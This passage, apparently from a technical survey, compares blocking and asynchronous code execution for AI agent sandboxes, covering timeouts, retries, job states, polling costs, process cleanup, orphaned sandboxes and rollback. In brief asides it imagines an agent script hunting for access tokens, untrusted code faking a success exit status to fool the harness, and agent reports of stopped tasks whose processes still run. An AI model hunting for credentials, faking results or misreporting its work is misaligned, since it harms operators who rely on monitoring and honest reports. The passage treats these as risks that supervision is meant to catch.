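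Setting `microtaskMode: 'afterEvaluate'` closes much of this gap by making Node.js run the guest's promise functions before the call returns, while the timeout still applies. The guest can still escape the timeout if the host has given it scheduling functions such as `setTimeout`, or if it attaches a function from the host to a promise, because that function goes into the host's queue. With this setting, host code that waits for a promise created by the guest may also never continue.

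QuickJS has no event loop of its own, so the host has to call `executePendingJobs` whenever the guest's promises are ready to continue. Each of these calls can block the host again, so a time limit has to cover them as well as the call that started the guest.

### When the caller gives up on a remote run

A remote sandbox avoids blocking the event loop. If the sales program enters an endless loop there, it uses the remote machine's processor, so the harness's timer still fires on schedule. The timer's effect depends on the product.

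When `exec` times out in Cloudflare's sandbox, the harness gets an error and the connection closes, but the program keeps running. To stop it, the harness has to delete the session or destroy the sandbox. If nobody has set a limit for the command, the session or the whole system, `exec` has no timeout.

A preview of version 1.0 of the same Cloudflare software separates the two meanings of "timeout". A limit on waiting ends only the wait, while a timeout passed to `exec` limits how long the program can run. When that time is up, a supervisor in the sandbox stops the program and can report that it ran out of time. The newer design is clearer, but it changes what the `exec` timeout does, so developers who upgrade should check which limit they are setting.

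Code that keeps running after its caller's deadline is a problem older than AI agents. gRPC, a widely used system for calls between programs on different machines, lets the caller set a deadline and notifies the other side when it passes. gRPC's *Cancellation* explains that the library generally cannot interrupt the code handling the request, so that code has to check regularly whether the call has been cancelled and stop itself. Unreviewed code from a model can't be relied on to do this, so the software around it has to stop it.

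A limit on the program's running time may not help if the sandbox itself disappears. In February 2026, a user of E2B (2026), which provides sandboxes for agents, reported that a blocking command hung forever after a sandbox became unreachable. The user blamed a missing limit on how long the client waits for data. The report describes a single occurrence, but a harness without such a limit cannot recover from this failure, because it keeps waiting for a reply from a machine that no longer exists.

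### What a timeout does not reveal

After a timeout, the caller knows only that no answer arrived in time. gRPC's *Core concepts, architecture and lifecycle* explains that the two sides of a call decide independently whether it succeeded, and they may disagree. A program can finish successfully and send a reply that arrives after the deadline, so the caller records a failure. The caller gets the same error code, "deadline exceeded", if it was unable to send the request.

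This matters most when the program changes something outside the sandbox. Suppose the sales program adds today's sales to a running total in a database, and the call times out after 30 seconds. The harness then has to decide whether to run the program again.

| What happened before the timeout | What a second run does |
|---|---|
| The request never reached the sandbox | Adds the sales once, as intended |
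| The program is still running | Both copies may add the sales |
| The program finished, but the reply was late | Adds the sales a second time |
| The sandbox failed partway through | Depends on how far the first run got |

The caller cannot tell these cases apart, so an automatic retry is risky unless the operation is idempotent, meaning that performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. A program that only reads the table and prints a summary is idempotent, as is one that replaces today's entry instead of adding to a total.

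For other operations, the harness has to find out what happened before it retries. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), a guide for laboratories whose agents control instruments, recommends checking with the service that does the work before resubmitting a request, because the service may have accepted it even if no answer came back. The service therefore needs a record of the request that survives the broken connection, which a plain blocking call does not create.

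The harness can make the uncertain case rarer by setting a shorter time limit for the sandbox than for the caller. If the sandbox stops the program after 25 seconds and the caller waits for 30, the caller will normally receive a report that the program ran out of time. If the connection is lost, the caller may still receive no report of what happened.

### Lost output and no way to step in

A plain blocking call returns all its output at the end. If the sales program prints the totals for eleven months and gets stuck on the twelfth, a caller that stops waiting receives an error and none of the totals. Without output to show where the program got stuck, the model may run it again with a longer limit.

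Cloudflare's `exec` offers a partial solution by passing each piece of output to the harness as it arrives. A command can also write its output to a file in the sandbox, where a later command can read it if the sandbox still exists. But the model still cannot read the first lines, notice that it chose the wrong column, and correct the program while it runs, because the model's next turn begins only after the call returns.

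CLI Agent Spec's *Async Job / Polling Protocol Absence* illustrates a worse result with a command that installs software on a production system. The command prints nothing for eight minutes, then the agent's timeout stops it and leaves the system partly updated. Without any output, the agent can't tell whether the installation is slow or stuck, and stopping it does more harm than waiting might have.

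The user has to wait as well. At scientific facilities, collecting data from an instrument can take minutes or hours. According to the guide for those laboratories, a single-threaded synchronous harness cannot answer the user during that time. Starting the tool in the background is often not enough, because common interfaces to language models require a result after every tool call before the conversation can continue. If the harness inserts the user's new question while the result is missing, the model's provider will probably reject the whole request. The harness therefore needs to supply a placeholder result, such as a notice that the job has started.

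### When waiting is the better choice

The main advantage of blocking calls for agents is that commands run in order. If one command writes `summary.csv` and the next reads it, the file is complete before the second command starts. The model receives each result before it takes another action, and none of its other commands is changing the files in the meantime.

Models have found asynchronous tool calls difficult. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 712 combinations of two or three tasks, where tool results arrived late and the models could work on another task in the meantime. The delays lowered scores by varying amounts compared with immediate results. Weaker models often started the next step before the previous result had arrived, and sometimes made up missing values. GPT-4.1, the best performer, completed 38% of the combinations correctly. The models date from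 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

Synchronous logs are also simpler, because each call comes directly before its result. If the harness crashes, only the last call can be missing a result, so an investigator knows which action is in doubt. *Agentao* (2026) describes the extra work required when calls can run in parallel and users can cancel them. The system has to keep calls to the same tool from overlapping, pass cancellations on to the tools, record an ending for every call that started, and give the model a result for every call, even one that the user cancelled.

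A normal return also means that the program has ended, although background processes it started may still be running. The harness therefore does not need to keep a list of jobs or decide how often to check on them. For the same reason, some work should stay synchronous even when it is slow. The guide for scientific facilities recommends synchronous workers for controlling instruments, for concurrency and safety reasons.

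Blocking calls suit code that should finish quickly, is safe to rerun, and produces no output that anyone needs before it ends. Calculations, small data analyses and short tests usually meet all three conditions. For example, in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), models analyze data with short Python programs that have no access to files or the network, and the harness ends each program after 100 seconds. The model receives the timeout as an ordinary error and can try again with a faster calculation. Retrying is safe because the first attempt could not change anything outside the sandbox.

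Cloudflare also recommends `exec` for builds and package installations. These work as synchronous calls if they reliably finish within the time limit, but an installation that stops halfway can leave files that interfere with the next attempt. A web server is supposed to keep running, so a blocking call to start one can only end in a timeout or a crash.

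## How asynchronous execution works

In asynchronous execution, the program runs as a job with its own identifier, status and lifetime. If the connection drops or the harness restarts, the harness can find the job again, provided it saved the identifier outside its own memory.

### From submission to result

Suppose the sales table now covers ten years and the summary takes an hour. *Async Jobs*, the guide to a service that runs Python code, describes the usual steps. The harness submits the code and its input. The service saves them, puts the job in a queue and returns an identifier. When a worker process is free, it runs the code. Meanwhile, the harness can use the identifier to check the job's status or request cancellation. Later, it can use the same identifier to collect the result and any files the code wrote.

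If the reply to the submission gets lost, the harness has no identifier with which to check whether a job exists. The service therefore accepts an idempotency key, a label that the harness sets before it submits the job, such as `sales-summary-december`. A second submission with the same key and the same contents returns the existing job. If the contents differ, the service rejects the request. Without a key, every submission creates a new job.

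Identifiers also have to be unique. NVIDIA's *Deep Research Sandbox Notes* describe a research agent that names each sandbox after its job. If a client reuses an identifier, the new job can end up in the old job's sandbox, with the old job's files.

Many products offer blocking and background runs through the same function. In E2B's *Sandbox async*, `run` normally waits for the command to finish, but with `background=True` it returns a handle. The harness can use the handle to read output as it appears, send text to the program, wait for it or kill it. A model that notices a wrong column in the early output could stop the program instead of waiting an hour for it to finish. The program keeps running if the harness disconnects, and the harness can reconnect later using the process number. E2B's default 60-second limit on the command's connection also applies to background commands, so a long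 run needs a different setting.

Agents that work in a terminal on the user's own computer can do the same on a smaller scale. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that gives each background command a seven-character identifier and can list all of them with their status and running time. The agent also compares commands with 16 patterns typical of web servers and moves any match to the background, so the model doesn't have to request this.

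### Job states

The states in the table below come from *Async Jobs*, except for "waiting for input", which comes from the tasks extension of the Model Context Protocol.

| State | What has happened | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Queued | The service has saved the job, but no worker has started it | A worker can start it; the caller can cancel it |
| Running | The guest program is executing | The program can finish or fail; the service can stop it at a limit; the caller can check on it or request cancellation |
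| Waiting for input | The job needs an answer before it can continue | The user or the model can answer |
| Succeeded | The program ended normally | The caller can collect the result |
| Failed | The program ended with an error | The caller can read the error and submit a corrected job |
| Timed out | The program reached its time limit | The caller can submit a new job with a longer limit or less data |
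| Out of memory | The program reached its memory limit | The caller can submit a new job with more memory or less data |
| Cancelled | Someone asked the service to stop the job | The caller can submit a new job |

The last five states are terminal, so a job can't leave them. Running the code again creates a new job, and *Async Jobs* records the old one as its parent. A harness that waits for a job has to check for every terminal state. If it checks only for "succeeded", it will keep waiting after a crash.

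A task marked "completed" may have failed. In the Model Context Protocol, a tool call that returns an error still counts as "completed", according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol. "Failed" applies only when the protocol request itself goes wrong, so a sales program that crashes because of a missing column could end up as "completed". CoreWeave, a cloud company that provides sandboxes, similarly warns that if something other than the client stops a sandbox, the system may report a normal completion, and the client cannot tell the difference. The harness should therefore also check the program's exit status and whether the expected result exists.

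### Polling and notification

A harness can detect that a job has finished by polling (checking its status at intervals) or by receiving a notification from the service. Polling only requires the service to respond to status requests, but the harness detects the end of the job half an interval late on average. In the Model Context Protocol, the server specifies the polling interval. *Async Jobs* also offers a compromise in which the harness requests the result and the service holds the request open for up to a minute.

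Polling costs an agent less when the harness does it than when the model does. A status check by ordinary software costs almost nothing, but each check by the model is a model call, and its answer makes the conversation longer, which raises the cost of later checks. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) gives the cost of *n* checks as about *nc* + *hn*(*n* + 1)/2, where *c* is the cost of a single check and *h* is the amount each check adds to the cost of every later one. For long waits, doubling the number of checks nearly quadruples the cost.

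One simulation compared three ways to monitor a job that took between 10 minutes and 24 hours, using one small model. When the model checked every 15 minutes and kept its whole conversation, it used 273 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for the shortest job and 152,025 for the longest. When it received only the current status at each check, it used 11,881 tokens for the longest job. When a plain script monitored the job and called the model once at the end, the model used about 205 tokens, however long the job took.

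Hunt and colleagues work for a company whose product performed worse than the script. In that product, agents write down what they are waiting for, and another model matches finished jobs to these notes. This process used about 920 tokens per job. The product lets agents describe complicated conditions in ordinary language, but the script is the better choice for a single job.

Notifications can also fail to arrive. If a job finishes after the harness checks its status but before the harness registers for a notification, the harness won't receive one. Checking the status again after registering solves this problem. In another simulation by Hunt and colleagues, the model that matched events to notes missed 9 of 250, and each miss would have left an agent waiting indefinitely.

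Other systems may deliver the same notification twice. *Diamond Agent* (2026) describes a system that runs jobs on supercomputers. It delivers every event at least once, with a fixed identifier that lets the receiving software discard repeats. To be safe, a harness can use notifications for speed and also poll occasionally in case one gets lost.

An agent that starts a background job has to account for whether its harness ends the run when the agent's turn ends, because a notification is useful only while the run continues. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model Qwen3.7-max started a forecasting job in the background, wrote that it would check the results later, and ended its turn with a question about what to do next. No user was there to answer, so the harness treated the end of the turn as the end of the run and killed the job, and the model scored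 zero. The same behavior could have worked in the coding system of *Sema Code* (2026), which adds a notice to the model's conversation when a background job ends, prompting the model to continue.

### One long call becomes three short ones

The AI Alliance's *Toolkit stable workaround* shows how polling can replace an unreliable blocking call. It is a design note for CUBE, software that runs benchmarks for agents. On one remote cluster, between 6 and 9% of CUBE's blocking calls hung. In every hang the engineers observed, the command had finished in the container, but the reply never arrived. Retrying wastes little time when a command takes a few seconds, but it repeats all the work of a long test suite. One 30-minute suite hung on both attempts.

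The engineers replaced each long call with three short ones:

1. **Start.** The harness starts the command in the background, and the call returns in under a second. The container saves the command's output in one file and, when the command ends, its exit status in another.
2. **Check.** Every 15 to 30 seconds, the harness looks for the exit-status file.
3. **Collect.** Once that file exists, the harness reads the output.

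The harness can safely retry a check that hangs, but retrying a call that changes something is riskier. In one benchmark run, the harness was still using a blocking call to apply a patch, a set of edits to a project's code. The call hung, and the harness retried it. The retry failed because the first attempt had already changed the code, and the benchmark gave a score of zero. The new start call had the same weakness, because it could also reach the container and then hang before replying.

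The solution was a lock. Adapted to the sales program, it looks like this:

```sh
if mkdir /tmp/sales.lock 2>/dev/null; then
  (python summarize.py > /tmp/sales.out 2>&1
   echo $? > /tmp/sales.rc) & disown
fi
```

`mkdir` creates a folder and fails if the folder already exists. The operation is atomic, so if two start calls arrive at the same moment, only one can create the folder. That call runs the program, and any retry finds the folder and does nothing.

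The command then runs at most once, rather than exactly once as the AI Alliance says. If the container's shell dies after creating the lock folder but before starting the program, every retry will find the folder and the program will never run. The harness therefore still needs a deadline for the whole job.

The design note's longer code sample leaves out the lock and starts the command directly, so a developer who copied it and kept the automatic retries would bring back the original bug.

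The AI Alliance also estimates how often a short call would still fail. With a 6% chance of hanging and two retries, all three attempts have to hang:

0.06 × 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.000216, or about 0.02%

At the upper figure of 9%, the chance that all three attempts hang is about 0.07%. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but the same design note reports that the hangs came in bursts, so a call is more likely to hang if the previous one did. If each retry during a burst had a 50% chance of hanging, for example, the chance that all three attempts hang would be 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.5%, about 70 times the estimate for independent attempts at 6%.

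Waiting longer between retries would help, because a later attempt is more likely to fall outside the burst. The harness also shouldn't give up when all three start attempts hang. One of them has probably reached the container, and the regular checks will show whether the program ran. The AI Alliance forecast that more than 99% of long test runs would succeed with the new design.

With this design, the harness may detect a result up to 30 seconds late, and it has to fetch output of more than about 10 kilobytes in pieces. CUBE's other sandbox providers returned results reliably, so the engineers kept ordinary blocking calls for them.

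### Supervision from outside the guest

Because a job has an identifier, a program other than the original caller can watch it. This supervisor runs outside the guest and can stop the job even if the harness has crashed. In E2B, the supervisor can list the running commands in a sandbox, connect to one and kill it with a signal that Linux programs cannot ignore. The service in *Async Jobs* also records processor time, peak memory and a digital fingerprint of the code and input, which helps an investigator confirm later what ran.

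Reading a script's output as it appears gives the operator a chance to intervene. If an agent's script begins to search configuration files for access tokens, a supervisor monitoring the output may be able to stop the script partway through.

When code is untrusted, software outside the sandbox should record how the program ended, so that the supervisor has information the guest cannot change. CUBE keeps the exit status and the output in ordinary files inside the container. The AI Alliance designed these files to cope with a bad connection, not with hostile code. A program under test could write a 0 to the exit-status file before it finished, and the harness would record a success.

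A supervisor that checks every 30 seconds can stop a program that is gradually filling the disk, but it is too slow to stop a quick data leak. Network rules have to block such leaks in advance, and actions outside the sandbox may need approval before they happen.

Asynchronous execution creates problems of its own. Two jobs that write to `summary.csv` at the same time can overwrite each other's output. Results can arrive out of order, so the harness has to match each one to its request by identifier. A job also keeps running after the user has closed the laptop or changed their mind, and if everyone forgets about it, its sandbox is orphaned with all its access intact.

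### Both interfaces in one system

CoreWeave's Python library lets developers choose, for each call, whether to wait for the result or let the program continue. The library has a single asynchronous implementation, and most of its functions return an object immediately. Calling `.result()` on that object blocks until the operation finishes, while `await` pauses only the current function, so the rest of the program can continue. Both return the same results and raise the same errors.

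A simple script can therefore run ten commands in parallel by starting them all and then calling `.result()` on each. CoreWeave warns against calling `.result()` in a program with an event loop because it blocks the loop. If the result depends on other work in that loop, the program will wait forever.

The library's `wait()` function waits for the sandbox to start, while `wait_until_complete()` waits for the sandbox's main command to finish. A harness that calls `wait()` instead of `wait_until_complete()` may try to read a result that doesn't exist yet.

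Blocking is still more efficient for an agent when an operation is short. Hunt and colleagues block during a tool call that takes about four seconds, because ending the agent's turn and waking it again would require another model call.

### How models handle late results

Software can match a late result to its request by identifier, but the model has to decide what to do while it waits. In the AsyncTool benchmark of Shi and colleagues, which combines two or three tasks, the environment answers each function call with a notice that the result is not ready, then delivers it some turns later. If one task requires an analysis and then a chart, and another requires a file search, a good agent starts the analysis, runs the search while it waits, and requests the chart only after the analysis arrives.

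GPT-4.1 scored 96 out of 100 for choosing the right functions, and it completed 67% of the individual tasks and 38% of the combinations of tasks. Most of the drop from 67% to 38% comes from multiplying the chances of completing each task. A model that completes each task 67% of the time would complete about 45% of pairs and 30% of triples, or roughly 36% of the benchmark's mix of the two. The 38% figure alone is therefore weak evidence about the effect of delays.

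When Shi and colleagues fixed the delay at two turns, ten of the twelve models they retested did worse than in the main test. GPT-4.1 fell from 38% to 26% and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 29% to 15%, although Qwen-Max rose from 26% to 31%. Switching between tasks more often did not always mean a better score, because some models that switched often still lost track of which results they had. All five models that were given an example of a successful run in the prompt improved. The weakest, LLaMA-3.1-8B, gained the most, rising from 1.3% to 6.7%.

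Newer models still have trouble handling results that arrive asynchronously. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 200 tasks in which a main agent gave parts of the work to subagents running in parallel. The main agent either kept working and received each result separately, or received all the results together after every subagent had finished. All nine agents solved fewer tasks when results arrived separately, averaging 26.0% compared with 29.7%, and eight also used more tokens.

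Zeng and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 100, how well each agent responded to a particular late result. The average was 8.6 when a report arrived twice and 12.2 when a subagent failed. These averages include zeros for agents that ended the run before the result arrived. In one run, the main agent gave its final answer while a subagent still had a required set of plans, and the shutdown cancelled that subagent. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every result raised their overall scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

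A harness can prevent some of these errors without a better model. It can discard duplicate results before they reach the model and keep a run from ending while required jobs are unfinished. If the task can tolerate some delay, the harness can run jobs in parallel and deliver their results together, which keeps part of the time saved and gives the model less to track.

### Placeholders for unfinished results

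Researchers have also tried letting the model keep writing while its function calls run. In *Asynchronous LLM Function Calling*, Gim, Lee and Zhong (2024) proposed AsyncLM, which interrupts the model with a message when a function finishes. They trained models to handle these interruptions, and AsyncLM completed benchmark tasks 1.6 to 5.4 times faster than blocking calls did. A few weeks earlier, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2024) had proposed an event-driven design for agents that respond in real time, including by voice, and had also trained models to use it.

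Later systems work with unmodified models. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) ran several copies of a model at once with shared memory, so the model could react to video or system logs while still reasoning. They also let models define their own parallel routines, but found this was not yet reliable.

*Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses futures, which are placeholders for results that do not exist yet. If the model requests a sales summary, for example, the software starts the program and immediately returns a label such as `future_1`. The model can then request a chart of `future_1`, and the software holds that request until the summary is ready. To get the actual figures, the model calls the function `await_future`. The software also adds finished results to the conversation between the model's turns.

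By default, the functions still run one after another, in the order the model requested them, so time is saved only because the model keeps writing while they run. Developers can label the data that each function reads and writes, and the software then runs functions in parallel if they don't conflict. If a function fails, the software cancels everything that depends on it and leaves the rest running. It then tells the model which calls failed and which it cancelled.

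The possible gain depends on three times: how long the model spends writing (*T*<sub>LLM</sub>), the combined running time of all the functions (*T*<sub>tool</sub>), and the running time of the longest chain of functions that have to wait for one another (*T*<sub>cp</sub>). The greatest possible speedup is

(*T*<sub>LLM</sub> + *T*<sub>tool</sub>) / max(*T*<sub>LLM</sub>, *T*<sub>cp</sub>)

If the model writes for 40 seconds and requests three independent analyses of 40 seconds each, asynchronous execution can make the task at most 4 times faster (160/40). If each analysis needs the result of the one before, the limit is 1.33 times (160/120). If the model writes for 40 seconds and requests a single hour-long job, the limit is only about 1.01 times, because overlapping the two saves at most 40 seconds.

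Futures produced modest gains in tests. On 300 software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite, they made an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol 1.40 times faster, and it solved 79.3% of the bugs, compared with 79.0% without futures. They made web searches with GPT-4o 1.26 times faster, while accuracy fell from 54.8% to 53.2%. The search test compared only 31 pairs of tasks, too few to rule out a real loss of accuracy.

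Running functions in parallel is safe only if the labels are right. When Feng and colleagues had a language model write the labels, it missed a conflict in 3.8% of 1,812 pairs of functions. Either function in such a pair could read or overwrite data while the other was still changing it. These mistakes did not lower the agent's accuracy on the study's benchmark. Still, for functions that change important data, a person should check the labels or keep the default order.

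Futures also let a model commit to an action before it has seen the result the action depends on. Feng and colleagues recommend them for sending emails and booking tickets, because the model can continue without the output, but those actions are also hard to undo. If the model emails the summary in `future_1` to a customer, a wrong summary may go out before the model has read it. For actions like these, the harness should require the model to see the result first.

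## Cancelling, cleaning up and resuming runs

A harness that cancels a request only stops waiting for the answer. Stopping the code is a separate operation, which can itself fail.

### Stopping a single command

Suppose an agent runs the tests for the sales program. The shell starts a test runner, which starts a small database. These are three separate processes, and a signal that kills the shell doesn't reach the other two. When a parent process dies, Linux assigns its children to another process, usually the first one the system started, and they keep running.

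Muku (2026), in *MemMux*, started ten stand-in agents on one machine, each with a child process, and then killed only the parents. All ten children survived and held 303 megabytes of memory. Muku recommends signalling the parent and all its descendants while the parent is still alive, because the record of which processes descended from it is lost when it dies.

Linux also has process groups for this purpose. A child process normally belongs to its parent's group, and one signal can reach every member. In Amazon's Sandman, a small daemon (a background program) inside each sandbox runs the agent's commands and kills a command's process group when it times out. Yan and colleagues tried this in eight scenarios, and it removed every leftover process in seven. In the eighth, the child had left the group by starting its own session, as background services often do deliberately.

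Muku's tool looks for such escapes by listing all processes once a second. It found all ten that Muku staged, but it can miss a child process that escapes before appearing in a listing. Deleting the whole container is more reliable because the kernel then ends every process inside, whatever its parent or group. But the agent also loses its unsaved files.

An agent's report that it stopped a task is weak evidence that the process has ended. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that a task's identifier refers to a wrapper around the command, so the real process may still be running after a reported stop.

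Leftover processes also interfere with output. A child process inherits its parent's output stream, so a harness that reads until the stream closes may wait for the child long after the command has ended. In an early version of Sandman, leftover children blocked sandboxes that still passed their health checks. The engineers added the group kill and made the health check run a real command, and later production runs had fewer hangs.

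The daemon also has to keep reading output it doesn't need. If it stops reading, the stream's buffer fills and the program blocks in the middle of a write, but if it stores everything it reads, it can run out of memory. In one test with an endless stream, the old daemon reached a 2-gigabyte memory limit, and the kernel killed it after 9.6 seconds. The new daemon, which keeps a limited amount of output and discards the rest, read more than 5 gigabytes and then stopped the command at its normal 20-second limit.

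### Sandboxes that outlive their callers

Sandman creates its sandboxes through Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. Creation takes seconds, and the training job may cancel its request before the sandbox is ready. If Kubernetes has already accepted the request, it finishes creating the sandbox anyway. If the job has submitted a second request by then, it ends up with two sandboxes and uses only one.

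In a stress test of an early version, the job created 13,516 sandboxes for its agents. Sandman deleted 7,612, and Kubernetes removed the remaining 5,904 only when the whole job shut down. Running agents could have been using up to 1,723 of these, so at least 4,181 were orphans that no agent was using. Yan and colleagues estimate that the incident lost at most about 1,350 hours of GPU time.

They identified three ways in which a sandbox can outlive its caller:

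| What happens | Why nobody cleans up | What Sandman does now |
|---|---|---|
| The caller cancels or times out during creation | The caller has left before the sandbox exists | Finishes the creation, then deletes the sandbox or keeps it for another request |
| Kubernetes saves the request but returns an error | The caller takes the error to mean that no sandbox exists | Looks the sandbox up by name and deletes it if its identifier matches the request |
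| A deletion fails, or its confirmation gets lost | The caller assumes that the deletion worked | Repeats the deletion until Kubernetes confirms it |

In the first solution, Sandman finishes creating a sandbox even though nobody wants it any more, because a deletion sent during creation could arrive before the sandbox exists and so miss it. A cancelled caller therefore has to wait for the creation to finish. An earlier attempt to solve the problem by changing only the timeout failed.

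As a fallback, each sandbox's record in Kubernetes lists the training job's container as its owner. When that container disappears, Kubernetes deletes its sandboxes. In one check, this took about 11 seconds.

The engineers tested the cleanup code against a simulated Kubernetes interface, with cancellations and errors at 25 different points. The final version left no sandbox without an owner in 1,000 simulated trials or in 25 trials on a real cluster. The simulation did not include scheduling or competition for resources, so it provides little evidence of how often leaks occur in production.

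They also compared Sandman with three open-source systems. Each client requested 300 sandboxes and cancelled requests at random moments within ten seconds. Sandman left no sandboxes behind after 254 cancellations, and agent-sandbox left none after 210. OpenSandbox left 191 running after 215 cancellations. CubeSandbox's client, which uses blocking calls, kept creating sandboxes after cancellation, and all 19 cancelled sandboxes remained.

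OpenSandbox would do better in ordinary use than it did in this test. The test gave its sandboxes a lifetime of four hours instead of the default ten minutes and counted the sandboxes left over as soon as the client exited. Amazon's engineers had also spent more time tuning their own system, and most configurations ran only once.

Sandman's cleanup still has gaps. It keeps its list of unfinished deletions in the training job's memory, so the list is lost if the part of the job holding it stops. Kubernetes then has to clean up, but only after the job's container is gone. In one case, a component that had not been shut down properly kept its sandboxes for about ten minutes after the job ended. Sandman also doesn't periodically search the cluster for sandboxes without an owner, so it would not detect sandboxes leaked in a fourth way, if there is one.

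### Why Sandman sends each command only once

Sandman retries a refused request to create a sandbox up to 30 times, but it never resends a command. A sandbox has a name and an identifier, so Sandman can check whether an earlier request created it. A command leaves no such record and may have run halfway before the timeout. The daemon also has no equivalent of a job service's idempotency keys, so it can't recognize a repeated request. In practice, the model usually decides whether to run the command again, and it can at least check whether a file such as `summary.csv` exists.

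### When the agent loop disappears

DeepSeek's cluster routinely preempts training jobs (stops them to give their GPUs to other work). In earlier versions of DeepSeek's training system, the agent loop ran inside the GPU job, so preemption ended the loop but left the sandbox intact on another machine.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company first dealt with this. DSec kept an ordered log of every command in a sandbox and its result. Suppose the training system last saved its state after the eighth command, but the agent had already finished the twelfth when the system stopped. After the restart, the system goes through commands nine to twelve again, and DSec returns their recorded results without running them. If the tenth command added today's sales to a running total, those sales are still counted only once. The log also lets an investigator trace which command caused a change.

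This worked, but the training system had to reconcile its own saved state with the state of each sandbox. DeepSeek moved the agent loop off the GPU machines starting with V4.1. In the setup Huang and colleagues describe, one sandbox on DSec holds the harness and its tools, and a separate worker container, also on DSec, manages that sandbox. Together they hold the complete state of the run, so a restarted GPU job only has to reconnect.

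The second design is better because nothing has to be reconstructed. However, it puts the harness in the same sandbox as its tools, which OpenAI advises against, although the worker container stays outside. DeepSeek's published experiments don't cover recovery after a preemption, so there are no figures for how much time or work either design saves.

### Pausing and resuming

While a training job waits for new GPUs, its sandboxes are idle but still occupy memory, so the training system sends DSec a request to pause them.

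To pause a container, DSec freezes all its processes and then lets the kernel move their memory to disk. On resume, it has the kernel start loading that memory back and unfreezes the processes without waiting for all of it to load. A program paused in the middle of a calculation continues from the next instruction.

To pause a microVM, DSec saves its memory and processor state in a snapshot and ends the Firecracker process that was running it. On resume, a new Firecracker process loads the snapshot. Unlike a paused microVM, which exists only as saved data, a paused container is a set of frozen processes that a restart of its machine would destroy.

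In both cases, the next request to a paused sandbox wakes it automatically, so the harness doesn't need to check whether it was paused. However, while the sandbox is paused, a server may close its connection to the program, or an access token may expire.

An alternative that uses fewer resources is to save only the files and destroy the sandbox. In *TenonAgent* (2026), the controller first stops sending new actions and copies the files from designated folders to permanent storage. It then saves a recovery record, which lists those files and the original environment, and destroys the sandbox only after that. If any earlier step fails, the controller keeps the sandbox. To resume, the controller builds a new sandbox, restores the files and checks them before it sends the next action. Programs that were running, and any files outside the designated folders, are lost.

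### Snapshots and rollback

A harness can also use snapshots to undo mistakes. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the harness can roll the sandbox back to a snapshot from before the deletion. Some agents roll back constantly because they use tree search, in which an agent tries several possible next steps, tests the results and returns to an earlier point when a path looks bad.

Rolling back only the files is risky. If the agent loads the sales table into an open Python session, edits it and saves the file, a rollback of the files alone leaves the edited version in memory, and the session's next command may write it back. Rolling back only the process leaves the older version in memory and the edited one on disk. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves and restores both together, between the agent's actions.

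DeltaBox is fast because little changes between two steps. In the searches analyzed, an average step changed 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox stores files in layers, of which only the top one is writable. It saves the files by freezing the top layer and putting an empty one above it, and rolls back by switching to the earlier set of layers.

To checkpoint memory, DeltaBox makes a frozen copy of the agent's process. The copy shares memory with the original until one of them changes something, so creating it takes little time. DeltaBox also writes a backup to disk, which it uses if it has discarded the frozen copy or if the agent had several threads or child processes running.

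The researchers compared methods on recorded tree searches in which an agent fixed bugs in public software. An average search saved its state 26.4 times and restored it 27.8 times. The last column shows these counts multiplied by the average times.

| Method | One save | One restore | Waiting time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, restart the agent and repeat its commands | 0.3 s, once per search | 14.2 s | about 6.6 minutes |
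| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s | about 40 s |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | about 40 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s, while the model is writing | 0.002 s | about 0.05 s |

A restore from DeltaBox's disk backup takes about 9 milliseconds. In full replays of 12 searches, runs on E2B took 1.64 to 1.86 times as long as the model's writing and the agent's actions alone, and runs on DeltaBox took 1.01 to 1.02 times as long. A harness that rolls back once after a mistake could still use E2B or CubeSandbox, because a half-second delay would hardly matter.

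The compared systems also restore different amounts of state. E2B and CubeSandbox restore an entire virtual machine, while DeltaBox restores one process and the task's code repository inside a virtual machine that keeps running. If the agent changed a file elsewhere in that machine or changed the kernel's state, the change survives a DeltaBox rollback.

Keeping many snapshots uses memory. Without any limit, DeltaBox's memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 saves. To save memory, DeltaBox can skip the snapshot after commands that only read files, and rerun those commands if needed. Such commands accounted for 77% of the saves in one measurement. It can also delete snapshots that the search will never return to.

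A snapshot preserves everything, including secrets. DeepSeek lets agents prepare training environments in DSec and saves their disk changes for later use. Before saving, it removes leftover data, because a reference answer left in a file would be available to every agent that trains in that environment.

### What a rollback cannot undo

If the sales program emails its summary to a customer, restoring the sandbox does not recall the email. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes an agent that rents a cloud server and then fails a check. Restoring the agent's files leaves the server running, so the harness must send a separate request to shut it down. Some actions cannot be undone by a later request. Dong and colleagues also leave changes to remote databases for the database service to handle.

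A rollback can repeat an action the agent has already taken outside the sandbox. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes a payment using a reference number it generated. The agent then crashes, and the framework restores it to a point before the payment. An ordinary program would probably send the same request again, and the bank would recognize the reference number. The agent generates a new number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment. In tests with simulated services, the action happened twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

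The harness can reduce this risk by choosing the reference number itself and keeping it outside the state it rolls back. Services also need to keep their own records of used one-time approvals, because a restored agent may still hold an approval it has already used, and a service without such a record won't refuse it.

There is little research on cancelling, cleaning up and resuming runs. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state between sessions, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

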